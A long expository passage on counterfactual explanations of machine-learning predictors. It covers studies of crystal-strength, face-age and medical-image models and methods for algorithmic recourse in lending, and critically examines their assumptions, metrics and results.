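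None of the exact methods can handle anything close to the size of a pair of image networks. The search for a better powder involves only four attributes, but the difficulty grows with the number of units in the networks. A single layer that computes one value per pixel of a 256 by 256 tile has 65,536 units.

A limit on the predictor's slope gives a guarantee that takes less computation. If no attribute can move the prediction by more than L per unit, then closing a gap of Δ takes a total change of at least Δ/L. In the two-attribute problem this minimum is 2/4 = 0.5, which equals the distance of the answer found, so no smaller answer exists. For the invented tile, if the limit were 1,500 psi per unit, closing a gap of 200 psi would take a change of at least 0.133, so an answer of 0.2 would be at most 1.5 times the minimum. Pal and colleagues compute such limits for single attributes by multiplying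 the sizes of the weights through all the layers. Their method assumes that all effects add up and none cancel, so for a deep predictor behind a generator the limit would probably be too large to be useful.

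## What the searches found in crystals and faces

The Livermore group first tried its search on handwritten digits and celebrity faces in 2019, and on crystal images a year later. In 2025 Ha and Bender used similar searches to explain a network that estimates a person's age. All three studies rely on gradient descent, so none of them can prove that the changes it found are the smallest possible. How far to trust those changes depends on how well they agree with checks by other methods.

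### Digits and young faces

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Liu and colleagues took a classifier that read 99.10% of the test images correctly and searched the ten-number latent code of a GAN for changes that turned a 9 into a digit of their choice. When the target was a 2 or a 6, the 9 first became a 0.

Liu and colleagues thought these detours showed which digits the classifier treats as similar, but the detours could also come from the GAN. A GAN whose latent code placed the 0s between the 9s and the 6s would produce the same detour with almost any classifier. Repeating the search with a second GAN would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the study used only one.

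The same search can aim for the class an image already has. When Liu and colleagues searched for higher confidence in the current prediction, untidy digits became more regular. They call the resulting image a prototype. In another example, which changed a 9 into a 7, adding the distance penalty made the path smoother and the final change smaller.

The face experiments used AttGAN as the generator and a classifier that labels a photograph young or old. The study credits the classifier to the AttGAN paper and reports its "average accuracy" as 90.89%. That may be an average over several attributes, so the accuracy for age alone could differ.

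Liu and colleagues show three women whom the classifier labelled young. With "Young" frozen and the 12 other attributes free to change, the search added eyeglasses to all three faces to change the prediction to "old". They then found that glasses were much more common among people labelled old in the training photographs, and concluded that the classifier had probably learned to treat glasses as a sign of age.

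This is plausible, but two other factors could also explain why the search produced glasses. The 2019 distance penalty applied to pixel changes, which favours glasses because they cover few pixels. AttGAN also learned from CelebA, where glasses and age are correlated, so it may have made the skin look slightly older when it added glasses. The count of glasses in the training data can't rule out either explanation.

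The search gave a different result for two men labelled old. Making them look older barely changed the first man's face but changed the second's a lot, and making them look younger did the reverse. Liu and colleagues took this to mean that the first man was a typical "old" face and the second was close to "young". Hair attributes mattered most in these searches. Liu and colleagues call their results preliminary and don't report how often the search succeeded on a larger set of faces.

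### Thirty lots of powder

The crystal study is larger, though it has far fewer labels than images. Liu and colleagues began with 69,894 micrograph tiles from 30 lots of TATB and discarded the faulty ones, leaving 59,690. They trained the predictor on 53,721 tiles and kept 5,969 for validation. The predictor's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 66 psi, and its average error was 3.07%.

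Two materials scientists estimated the four attributes by eye. Every tile in a lot received the same four values, so the generator learned from 120 values in all, 30 for each attribute. AttGAN normally learns from separate labels for each photograph.

The group first tried to train a GAN to generate micrographs from scratch but failed, and suspected that it had too few images and labels. AttGAN's task is easier because it only alters a real tile. Three materials scientists found it hard to tell the edited tiles from real ones, and agreed that the edits matched the requested attributes. The paper gives no scores for this test.

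For the forward explanations, Liu and colleagues varied one attribute at a time in tiles from a strong lot (M), a middling one (AS) and a weak one (N). For the backward explanations, they show one tile each from lots N, AT and F, with a search for a higher prediction and another for a lower one. This table sets the two kinds of result side by side:

| Attribute | Forward: prediction when the attribute rises | Backward: change that raises the prediction |
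|---|---|---|
| Size | Falls in all three lots | Decrease |
| Facetness | Rises in all three lots | Increase |
| Porosity | Depends on the lot | Increase for N and AT, slight decrease for F |
| Polydispersity | Depends on the lot | Increase |

They also ran the backward search on every tile in a lot and averaged the changes. The averages agreed with the single-tile results on size, facetness and polydispersity. They concluded from this that making the crystals smaller appears to be the most effective way to raise the predicted strength.

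The two columns differ on polydispersity. Changing it alone has no steady effect, yet every backward search for a higher prediction increased it. Increasing it may raise the prediction only when the crystals are also smaller, which is the kind of combined effect backward explanation is meant to find. The difference could also arise because the forward and backward examples come from mostly different lots. A simple check would be to reset polydispersity to its original value in the finished edits and see how much of the gain remains.

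### Known lots and new ones

The validation tiles used for the 3.07% figure came from the same lots as the training tiles. Since all the tiles in a lot share one measured strength, a network could learn to recognise each lot by some surface detail and return that lot's strength. Such a network would score very well on the validation tiles without having learned what makes a powder strong.

Gallagher, Rever and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Compressive Strength of Consolidated Molecular Solids Using Computer Vision*, ran a stricter test on the same 30 lots. They trained a network on 29 lots, predicted the strength of the remaining one, and repeated this for each lot. The root mean square error was 206 psi and the average error 10%. Always guessing the mean strength gave 419 psi and 26%.

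So micrographs contain information about the strength of an unfamiliar powder. But the error is about three times as large as in the 2020 study, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks. The larger error is more relevant to an edited tile, which shows powder from a lot that nobody has made. It is about the same size as the 200 psi increase needed for the invented tile in the earlier sections.

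A predicted gain of 200 psi can still be useful. If the network overestimates both the original powder and the edited one by the same amount, the error cancels in the difference. Nobody has measured how often the errors cancel here.

Gallagher and colleagues also reached a different view of crystal size, concluding that it matters less than texture. They trained a simpler model on two kinds of image features. Features describing surface texture gave an average error of 13%, and features describing local shapes gave 19%.

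The two conclusions can both be true, because the 2020 search could change only four attributes, and "most effective" means most effective of those four. If fine texture has a larger effect than any of them, the search couldn't identify it by name, but it might still change texture indirectly. Suppose that lots with small crystals also tend to have a particular surface texture. The generator had only 30 size values to learn from, so it could change the texture whenever someone turns down "size", and the whole effect would be attributed to size.

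### Four changes where one might do

The single tiles change all four attributes despite the L1 penalty. Some of the small changes may be left over from gradient descent, but there may be a simpler reason.

Liu and colleagues presented a workshop version of the study a month earlier. It describes tiles from the same three lots and reports the same pattern, including the odd result for porosity in lot F, but its formula has the image distance that the later paper replaced. If both papers report the same searches, one of the formulas doesn't match the code, and the searches may never have had a penalty that favours changing few attributes.

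Lot averages can't show how sparse the individual explanations are. If half the tiles in a lot changed only in size and the other half only in facetness, the average would show changes in both, even though no single tile changed in both.

When the generator raises facetness, it also changes the crystals' size and size spread. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent effect of facetness is probably due in part to size. If facetness had no effect on the predictor, but raising it by 0.3 shrank the drawn crystals as much as lowering size by 0.1, the prediction for the invented tile would still rise by 100 psi. A gradient search would find that raising facetness raises the prediction and would include it in the explanation, even though the increase came entirely from the smaller crystals.

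Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, measured side effects like these in images of coronary arteries. Their generator had separate settings for the areas of two kinds of plaque and of the lumen, the channel that blood flows through. To make it follow the settings more closely, they trained it further with a regressor that estimated each area from the edited image. When they then changed only the area of non-calcified plaque, the lumen's area differed from its intended value by an average of 12.59 mm², compared with 5.75 mm² before the extra training.

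The regressor had probably learned to estimate the area partly from features elsewhere in the image, so the generator learned to change those too. Xia and colleagues replaced the regressor with a network that marks which pixels belong to each structure, and computed the areas from the marked pixels. The error in the lumen area fell to 6.32 mm², and the error in the plaque area fell from 14.63 mm² to 10.33 mm².

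AttGAN's attribute classifier has the same weakness as the regressor, since it only has to predict a label from the whole image. A network that outlines crystals might give the powder generator a cleaner "size" setting. Facetness would be harder, because it describes how the surfaces of a crystal meet rather than how much area it covers.

The attribute values are also imprecise. When Gallagher and colleagues asked two experts to rate the 30 lots on similar scales from 0 to 1, their ratings of the same lot had an average standard deviation of 0.11. A recommended change of 0.1 is therefore no larger than the uncertainty in the powder's starting value.

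Liu and colleagues don't report λ, so another group can't repeat the search exactly. They also don't report how often the search reached its target, so readers can't tell whether the three tiles are typical or whether the lot averages include searches that stopped short. They note that the generator's unedited copies shift the predictions slightly, but they don't say by how much.

The most important missing test is to make a new lot with smaller crystals, as the explanation suggests, and measure its strength. Liu and colleagues instead compared the advice with existing practice, and experts told them that reducing crystal size is already a common remedy for a weak powder. This agreement makes it more likely that the predictor learned something real, but it is weaker evidence than a successful new lot would be, because the group knew what to expect and the search found nothing that the experts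 would have had to test.

### Moving a face to a chosen age

Ha and Bender worked with faces, where anyone can judge whether an edit makes sense. To build their age predictor, they took a network already trained to classify faces and trained only its last layer on more than 500,000 photographs with known ages. They ran the searches on photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. The target age was 80 for photographs labeled "young" and 10 for those labeled "old".

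The two methods compared both use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. The first method edits pixels. At each step it adds a little noise to the edited image, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and gives the cleaned image to the predictor. The cleaning removes many of the faint patterns that would otherwise distort the prediction. The gradient passes back through the cleaning steps to the pixels. Once the prediction reaches the target, the method keeps only the areas that changed most and blends them into the original photograph.

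The second method uses a diffusion autoencoder to split the photograph into a short latent code for its overall content, such as the shape of the face, and a noise map for the fine detail. The search changes only the latent code. Neither method adjusts named attributes, so the changes still need to be named.

Both searches minimise the squared gap between the prediction and the target, with ages rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They stop when the gap is 0.05 or less, which is close to the predictor's validation error. Aiming for more precision would mostly fit the edit to the predictor's mistakes.

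The latent method also has an L1 penalty on the change in the code, with a weight of 0.00001. The penalty adds up over the whole code, so it can matter despite its small weight. If a code has 512 numbers and each moves by 0.5, the penalty is 0.0026, about equal to the squared gap at the stopping point (0.05², or 0.0025).

Ha and Bender tried several alternatives to this penalty:

| Distance penalty | Result |
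|---|---|
| None | Aggressive edits, some of them meaningless |
| On pixels | Very little change in the image or the predicted age |
| L2 on the latent code | Somewhat restrained edits |
| L1 on the latent code | More meaningful edits of better quality |

They judged these results by looking at the images, so the table doesn't show how large the differences were. It makes sense that the pixel penalty failed, though, because a person can't age by 60 years without most of the face changing, and the penalty applies to all of that change. For the same reason, they left the distance term out of the pixel method.

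Plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, worked only with impractically small steps, probably because some numbers in the code affect the prediction much more than others. If one gradient is a thousand times larger than another, a step size small enough for the first number hardly moves the second. Ha and Bender chose Adam, which divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradient, so all the numbers move at similar speeds. Even with Adam, large steps produced poor images because they moved the code outside the region that the decoder had learned to decode.

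This qualifies the finding by Wachter and colleagues that any optimiser that can train the model will also work for the search. They searched over a few table columns, whereas this search had to go through a large generator.

### A second opinion on the edits

A predictor can be fooled into giving the target age, so Ha and Bender trained a second age regressor and showed it the edited faces. It had the same design, but they retrained all of its layers so that it would be less likely to share the first one's weaknesses. If an edit really makes a person look older, both networks should respond. The table gives the average difference between their predictions, together with other measures of the edits:

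| Measure | Pixel method | Latent method |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two regressors (scale 0 to 1) | 0.260 | 0.184 |
| Attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Edited faces recognised as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Distance from real images (lower is better) | 30.9 | 26.7 |

The pixel method changed fewer attributes and preserved more of the person's identity, but the second regressor's predictions agreed less with its edits. Some of those edits were probably partly adversarial, shifting the first predictor's age estimate by decades through changes that had less effect on another network. A low count of changed attributes therefore doesn't reliably indicate a good explanation. Face recognition is also a doubtful measure of identity here, since software may fail to match a person at 20 with the same person at 80 even when the ageing is realistic.

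The latent method's figure of 0.184 is better but still large, at more than three times the tolerance at which the search stops. If the scale covers 100 years, the two regressors differed by about 18 years on the average edited face. Some of that gap would exist on unedited photographs too, but Ha and Bender don't report how much.

They also tested both methods on simple synthetic images, where the right answer is known. Each image contained a small red square on a plain grey background, and the predictor estimated how red the square was. The ideal edit changes only the square's colour. The pixel method came closer to this, with an average background error of 0.012 compared with 0.032 for the latent method. It also got the square's colour closer to the correct one. The latent method lost the fine noise in the image, and in one example it moved the square slightly.

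The better method therefore depends on the change. A method that leaves most pixels unchanged suits recolouring a square, which is a local edit, but is less suited to ageing, which affects the whole face.

Ha and Bender then set target ages of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 for one woman's face, which the predictor had estimated at 20. At 20, the latent method left her face unchanged, while the pixel method still made small changes because its final blending step always runs. For 10, the latent method gave her rounder eyes and darker hair, but it also darkened the whole picture. For 40, it added an earring and changed her smile and nose. Wrinkles, thinner hair and a wider neck became important at 60, and thinner lips and eyebrows at 80.

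A young-or-old classifier could have produced only one of these explanations. The series shows that the features that move a prediction from 20 to 40 can differ from those that move it from 60 to 80. Because the series comes from a single face, it doesn't show whether earrings matter in general.

### Adding the glasses separately

The latent method often added glasses when it made young people look old, much as the Livermore search had six years earlier. Ha and Bender tested whether the glasses themselves affected the predictor. They took photographs from the CelebA-HQ validation set, masked the area around the eyes, and used a commercial image editor to fill it in with glasses. Then they compared the predictions before and after the edit.

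The predicted age rose by seven years on average, with increases ranging from about five years to eleven, and the effect seemed stronger for men. This is a forward explanation that tests a backward one. It avoids two of the doubts about the 2019 result, because no distance penalty favored glasses and a different generator made the edits.

The result is still somewhat uncertain because the editor redrew the skin around the eyes along with the glasses and could have added a few lines there. Editing the same area without adding glasses would have measured that effect, but Ha and Bender don't report such a control. They also don't say how many photographs they used.

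*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) contains a similar example with a young-or-old classifier. An edit meant to make a face older left the prediction at "young". Adding either glasses or grey hair to that edit changed the prediction to "old". This is only one face, but it suggests that more than one network links glasses with age.

Ha and Bender call the link between glasses and age a spurious correlation. Glasses do help predict age across a large collection of photographs, so a predictor that uses them may be more accurate than one that ignores them. But it wrongly changes its age estimate when a person puts on glasses. The backward search exposed this error more convincingly than average accuracy could have.

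### Severity grades and cancer risk

Medicine has many predictions that are numbers or ordered grades. Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, found a way to reach a chosen grade without a search. They trained a diffusion autoencoder on unlabelled images, then fitted a linear classifier that separates healthy from diseased images by their latent codes. The boundary between the two classes is flat, and an image's distance from it serves as a measure of severity. If w is the code, n the direction at right angles to the boundary, and b a constant, then

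distance = (n·w + b) / ‖n‖

A straight-line fit converts the distance into a grade. To reach another grade, the method uses the fit in reverse to find how far to move the code along n. If one grade corresponds to 2 units of distance, going from grade 0 to grade 3 means moving 6 units. Moving along n gives the smallest L2 change in the code, because the shortest path between two parallel flat surfaces is at right angles to both. The method doesn't require choosing λ and can't get stuck in a local minimum.

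The method requires a predictor that is linear in the generator's code, which reduces accuracy. In grading spinal fractures, the method scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an ordinary network trained end to end scored 0.65. Another version of the method, trained directly on the grades, scored 0.59.

The edits also show that an exact solution can produce unintended changes in the image when the generator is imperfect. When Atad and colleagues pushed a vertebra far in the healthy direction, part of a lung appeared. Vertebrae higher in the spine break less often, so the model had apparently associated health with being near the lungs. In another case, the vertebra above the one being graded collapsed, while the graded vertebra in the centre stayed the same.

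A clinician who reviewed further examples found more problems. A spinal disc edited to show the most severe of five grades looked like grade II. Photographs of diseased retinas became blurred when the method edited them to look healthy. Some brain images changed size. These errors can help a developer find out what the model has confused, but a doctor couldn't use the edited images to show how a disease progresses.

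Rząsa, Zabdyr and colleagues (2026), in *COGENT*, return to gradient descent, with Sybil, a network that predicts lung cancer risk from a CT scan. They represent the scan as a collection of small three-dimensional blobs, each with a position, size, orientation and opacity. The search changes these numbers to minimize (s − t)², where s is Sybil's raw risk score and t is the chosen value. It uses the raw score because converting it into a probability makes the gradient very small when the probability is close to 0 or 1.

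COGENT clips each number to within a fixed limit ε of its original value, rather than using a distance penalty. This keeps the edit close to the original but doesn't make it sparse, since every number can still change by up to ε. To get a compact explanation, Rząsa and colleagues let the search change only selected blobs and then highlight the 10% that changed most.

This ranking by total change is a poor measure of how much each number matters. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every number moves by the same amount, up or down. A number with a weak but steady effect can therefore move as far as one with a strong effect. The total change shows how consistently the gradient pointed in one direction.

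Rząsa and colleagues also ask whether the highlighted blobs coincide with the tumour. But their pipeline keeps only the blobs inside a tumour mask before the search begins. If the mask stays in place for this comparison, the changes will be in the tumour whatever Sybil responds to. Letting the search edit the whole lung would be a fairer test.

### Measured properties as classes

Researchers often turn measured quantities into classes. In *Protein Counterfactuals via Diffusion-Guided Latent Optimization*, Kłos, Bender and Kades (2026) looked for small changes to a protein's sequence that would make a predictor classify it as stable, active or fluorescent. All three properties came from measurements. For stability and activity, they removed the middle third of the data and split the rest into high and low classes. They leave numerical targets to future work, although one of them had already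 used such targets for faces.

The comparison with plain gradient descent shows why the decoded results need checking as well as the success rate. Gradient descent on the latent code, using an ordinary predictor and no generator to constrain it, reached the target class every time. But every edited code decoded to the original protein, with no amino acids changed.

Kłos and colleagues smoothed the predictor, used a diffusion model to keep the code realistic, and limited each step to a few positions in the sequence. For stability and activity, the method also succeeded every time, changing an average of only 2.3 and 2.5 building blocks respectively. For fluorescence, it succeeded on 19% of the proteins. They suspect that some proteins needed more than the five changes allowed.

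Unlike the crystal study, the protein study could confirm some of its suggested changes with existing laboratory measurements. In 38 of roughly 6,900 searches, the search arrived at a protein that was already in the data with the opposite label. Several of these proteins came from the test set, which the predictor had not seen in training. The share is tiny partly because the data contain only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Computer checks suggest that the remaining proteins would fold plausibly, but nobody has made them to test this.

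## From explaining a model to advising a person

When the search on the invented tile ends with "make the crystals smaller by 0.2", it has shown only that the predictor would give 1,800 psi for the edited image. It has not tested whether the laboratory could make such a powder or whether the powder would be stronger once pressed, though a reader can easily take the sentence to mean both.

The process that shrinks the crystals might also leave more pinholes in them, in which case nobody can make the powder in the picture. Or the laboratory might make the powder and find that the pressed part is no stronger, because the predictor had responded to a surface texture that usually comes with small crystals but doesn't affect strength.

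Loan advice can go wrong in the same two ways. A lender's model might approve a 30-year-old applicant if the age on the form were 45. This helps explain the model but doesn't help an applicant who needs the money this year. Or the applicant might get the model's approval by moving a debt into a spouse's name, but the household would owe as much as before and be no more likely to repay.

### What recourse requires

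Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model by changing attributes that are within their power to change. The formula resembles the one for a backward explanation:

minimise cost(a; x) over a

subject to R(x + a) = approve, with a in A(x)

Here x is the person's record, a is a list of changes to it, and A(x) is the set of changes open to that person. For an immutable attribute, such as age in most loan decisions, the only permitted change is zero. Some attributes can change in only one direction. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Others must be whole numbers, so the number of credit cards can go from 5 to 3 but not to 0.5.

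Attributes such as income also need a range, and choosing it takes judgement. If the range is too narrow, the formula will wrongly show that a person has no options. A very wide range can make a model appear to offer recourse to someone who would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. Ustun and colleagues prefer wide ranges, because the high cost of absurd changes will make them easy to spot.

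Cost replaces distance, and they measure it in percentiles of the population. One version takes the largest shift in any attribute. If a person's cheapest option costs 0.25 on this measure, every route to approval moves some attribute by at least 25 percentiles. Another version makes a rise harder for people who are already near the top:

cost = log[(1 − Q) / (1 − Q′)]

Q is the person's present percentile, written as a fraction, and Q′ is the new one. Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile costs 0.105, and going from the 90th to the 95th costs 0.693. (The printed formula has the fraction the other way up, which would make these costs negative.)

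### A list of changes that is complete

Like Russell's integer program, the method of Ustun and colleagues works for linear models and keeps the target as a strict condition. It starts from a menu of allowed changes. Suppose a rejected applicant is 3 points short of approval and has this invented menu:

| Attribute | Change | Points gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Down by $1,000 | 1 | 0.10 |
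| Debt | Down by $3,000 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Savings account | Open one | 2 | 0.15 |
| Credit cards | From 5 to 3 | 1 | 0.20 |

Each line has a switch that is 0 or 1, and at most one switch per attribute can be on. The solver finds the lowest-cost set of switches that gains 3 points. Here, that set is paying off $1,000 and opening a savings account, at a cost of 0.25. The program then forbids that combination of attributes and solves again, which gives the savings account and the credit cards at a cost of 0.35. Repeating this produces a list of options, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset, and applicants can choose the option that suits them.

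The changes on the menu add at most 6 points in total. If the applicant were 7 points short, the solver would prove that no permitted change leads to approval. A gradient search that finds no change doesn't prove that none exists, so it can't establish that a model denies someone recourse. In the paper's tests, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

That speed makes it practical to audit a model across a population. On 30,000 credit-card records, Ustun and colleagues compared models that differed only in how strongly training pushed their weights towards zero. Accuracy barely changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people could no longer gain approval through any change open to them. An attribute recording whether a person had ever defaulted blocked them. If a lender recorded only recent defaults instead, those people could become eligible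 again.

Another test left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median cost for young adults was then 0.66, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages.

One flipset shows how little the method has to do with repayment. The changes listed for a 28-year-old include raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. A person could do this, and together with the other listed changes it would win the model's approval, but no lender would want to recommend it.

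### REVISE: searching among likely records

A flipset can also describe a person who is very unlikely to exist, because the program treats each attribute separately. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, tried to avoid this with a generator. Their method, REVISE, works as follows:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on the records used to train the predictor. This is an encoder and decoder whose codes follow a simple known distribution, so that the decoder can also draw new records.
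2. Encode the rejected person's record x as a latent code z.
3. Decode z into a record G(z), run the predictor on it, and compute prediction loss(R(G(z)), approve) + λ × distance(x, G(z)). The weight λ is on the distance here.
4. Take a gradient step in z, and repeat from step 3 until the predictor approves the decoded record.
5. List every attribute in which the decoded record differs from the original.

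The generator in the Livermore method takes attributes as input and produces an image, while the one in REVISE produces the attributes themselves. The search in REVISE therefore can't change one attribute by itself, and other attributes that usually vary with it in the data tend to change too. For attributes that must stay fixed, Joshi and colleagues propose a generator that takes them as input and produces only the others.

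They compared REVISE with the integer program on the credit-card data, using a linear model. For one client whom the model expected to default, the two methods gave these answers:

| Attribute | Original | REVISE | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bill in six months | 2,240 | 3,461 | no change |
| Largest payment in six months | 110 | 100 | no change |
| Months of high spending, out of six | 6 | 0.05 | no change |
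| Latest bill | 2,050 | 1,768 | no change |
| Latest payment | 80 | 28 | 6,010 |
| Overdue count | 1 | 1.76 | no change |
| Months overdue | 12 | 1.05 | no change |
| Marital status (code) | 0 | no change | 1 |

Joshi and colleagues rightly call the integer program's answer unrealistic. Its payment of 6,010 is nearly three times the latest bill and contradicts the unchanged entry for the largest recent payment, which is 110. Their complaint about the change in marital status is less fair. Ustun and colleagues let only education, spending and payments change when they audited the same data, so that flaw comes from the settings used in the comparison.

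REVISE spreads the change over seven attributes, and the sums of money are more moderate. The other changes are harder to defend. High-spending months drop from six to almost none, the overdue count rises to a fraction, though it must be a whole number, and the client is supposed to pay less. A client also can't reduce the number of past months overdue by doing something today.

The generator also does not reliably prevent large or contradictory changes. For a second client, REVISE applied to a neural network raised the latest payment from 0 to 6,210 but the largest payment in six months only to 639. REVISE typically changed nine attributes, compared with two for the sparsest flipset.

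The weight λ also had surprisingly little effect on the average distance, which stayed between 3,607 and 3,608 as Joshi and colleagues varied λ from 0.00001 to 10. Perhaps most of that distance came from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of each record.

### When one change brings about another

A changed record can look likely even when the person can't bring about the change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a nearest counterfactual gives people the attribute values they need but not a way to reach them, because changing one attribute in the real world often changes others.

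In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a score of $200,000. The nearest counterfactual raises the balance to $30,000. But suppose people in this world save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + everything else

For this applicant, "everything else" is $2,500. If the salary rises to $85,000 and that amount stays the same, the balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. The score is then 85,000 + 140,000 = $225,000, which is enough without any other action. By the paper's measure, the $10,000 raise takes about half the effort of saving another $5,000.

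The side effects of a change can also cancel its benefit. Rice farmers might read that a higher field would improve the predicted yield, but if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, moving there may leave the prediction unchanged.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of finished records. For each candidate action, they compute everything that follows from it and check the model's decision on the result:

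minimise cost(action) over the possible actions

subject to R(record after the action and its effects) = approve

If no action sets an attribute directly, its new value is its old value plus the effects of any changes in its causes. A credit score, for example, can change only through something else, which makes it different from an attribute that nobody can change. Someone also has to decide whether an action adds to the usual causes or replaces them. Money borrowed from relatives adds to a bank balance that still grows with salary. A greenhouse replaces the usual cause, so the temperature inside no longer depends on altitude.

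They tried this on German credit records with an assumed causal diagram. For a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual required him to be six years older. Under their own method, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which by the causal equations would also shorten the loan to 22 months. This took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected people, the older approach required on average 39% more effort with one kind of model and 65% more with another.

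These percentages depend on the causal equations, which the paper fitted by linear regression to the same records. The paper proves that, if the equations are right, the new method never requires more effort than the old one. The experiment therefore measures how much effort people would save if the equations were right.

The same issue affects the powder generator. When it shrinks the crystals as it raises facetness, this is a defect for someone who wants to know what the predictor responds to, but a chemist might welcome it if making flatter faces really does produce smaller crystals. The generator learned only that the two occurred together in 30 lots, and that could be an accident of which recipes the laboratory tried.

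Writing down every causal equation is difficult. LEWIS, the system presented in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021), needs only a diagram of which attributes affect which, along with records of the model's inputs and decisions. Without the equations, it gives probabilities instead of definite answers. In one example, changing the purpose of a rejected applicant's loan to "furniture" would have had a 28% probability of leading to approval. LEWIS then uses an integer program to find the smallest set of actions with a high enough probability of success.

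### Approval without improvement

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the real outcome the model is meant to predict changes. Its example is a hospital that uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor with a cough could take cough drops and be let in, but would be just as infectious.

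Knowing the causal links between attributes doesn't prevent this. The method of Karimi and colleagues could recommend cough drops too, because its condition is still about the model's decision. König and colleagues change the condition:

acceptance: probability that the model approves after the action ≥ γ

improvement: probability that the real outcome is good after the action ≥ γ

The user chooses the level γ, and the search looks for the action that reaches it with the least effort. Only changing the causes of an outcome can improve it, so the search can leave out symptoms and consider actions such as vaccination.

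König and colleagues prefer to change the advice rather than build a model that ignores symptoms. Such a model would be less accurate, since symptoms are good evidence of infection as long as nobody suppresses them. König and colleagues also point out that a lender who guarantees approval for changes that improve nothing has promised to make wrong decisions.

Without such a guarantee, the advice may stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many people follow such advice and the company then retrains its model. Suppose a company screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of 100 applicants with high activity, 80 are qualified. The company advises 300 rejected applicants, 30 of whom are qualified, to be more active, and all 300 install a tool that posts trivial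 updates every day.

Of the 400 applicants who now have high activity, 110 (27.5%) are qualified. If the company invites only groups in which at least half are qualified, a retrained model will reject all 400, including the 80 who had earned their record. Suppose the 300 had instead been advised to take a master's degree, that 80 of the 100 existing degree holders were qualified, and that 210 of the 300 were qualified after finishing the degree. Then 290 of the 400 degree holders (72.5%) would be qualified, and the retrained model would still accept them.

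The GitHub and degree examples come from the paper, but the numbers are invented. König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice stays valid after retraining if the action a person took gives no information about the outcome beyond what their new attributes give. GitHub activity fails this test because it is an effect of skill, and an automatic tool can raise it without raising skill. In their experiments, both nearest counterfactuals and causal recourse often gave advice that was no longer valid after retraining. Advice aimed at improvement stayed valid across a wide range of simulated settings.

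A laboratory has no reason to inflate its own model's predictions, but it can do so by accident. Suppose slow crystallisation strengthens crystals and gives them smooth faces, and the model uses smoothness to predict strength. Polishing a weak powder would then raise its predicted strength without changing its real strength.

### What a counterfactual can do without a causal model

Improvement-focused advice requires the most knowledge, because the causal diagram has to include the real outcome as well as the attributes. Few lenders have such a diagram, and the guarantees no longer hold if it is wrong. The older, simpler counterfactual has some merit here because it doesn't need a causal diagram.

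Wachter and colleagues regard a counterfactual as a statement about how the model makes predictions, which need not match reality. Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. "If you had been a Capricorn, you would have got the loan" requires no theory of how star signs affect repayment, and it gives the applicant grounds for a complaint.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" lists three uses for an explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to see what would have to change for a better result under the current model. The first two need no causal model of the world. A recourse method can make a decision harder to contest, because it excludes immutable attributes from the search. If a lender's model penalises applicants for their race, a flipset (a list of changes that would reverse the decision) that holds race fixed will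 recommend paying off debts and won't reveal the discrimination.

For the third use, Wachter and colleagues suggest considering which attributes a person can change. They also mention combining changes, such as a new career and the income it would bring. This helps, but someone still has to know which changes go together.

Barocas and co-authors pointed out in 2020 that such advice rests on hidden assumptions, including that a person can change each attribute separately. Karimi and colleagues repeat their example of a better-paid job, which raises a person's income but also resets their length of employment. In that case, someone told to change only their income can't follow the advice. Advice may also stop being valid over time. König and colleagues cite Barocas and co-authors, among others, for the view that a recommendation should either stay valid indefinitely or carry a clear expiry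 date.

### Backtracking: changing the background causes

For Karimi and colleagues, acting on an attribute means setting its value and overriding its usual causes. Fatemi and colleagues instead use backtracking counterfactuals, in which every causal equation still holds and the difference comes from background causes that the equations leave unexplained.

For the loan applicant above, those are the salary itself and the $2,500 of "everything else" in the bank balance. With the same salary, a balance of $30,000 would require "everything else" to be $7,500. This is the same balance as in the nearest counterfactual, but we can now see that reaching it would have required the applicant's unexplained savings to triple.

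Their method, BRACE, penalises both kinds of change:

minimise ‖x − x′‖₁ + λ × ‖u − u′‖₂

subject to R(x′) = target, with x′ following from u′ by the causal equations

Here u and u′ are the original and altered background causes, and λ sets the weight on the difference between them. At λ = 0 the method reduces to the ordinary nearest counterfactual. As λ grows, the distance the visible attributes move has less influence on the search.

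One of their examples is a woman of 24 who wants $4,308 over 48 months, which a model classifies as high risk:

| Method | Loan | Months | Age | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | $4,308 | 48 | 24 | $90 |
| Nearest counterfactual | $4,308 | 32.8 | 24 | $131 |
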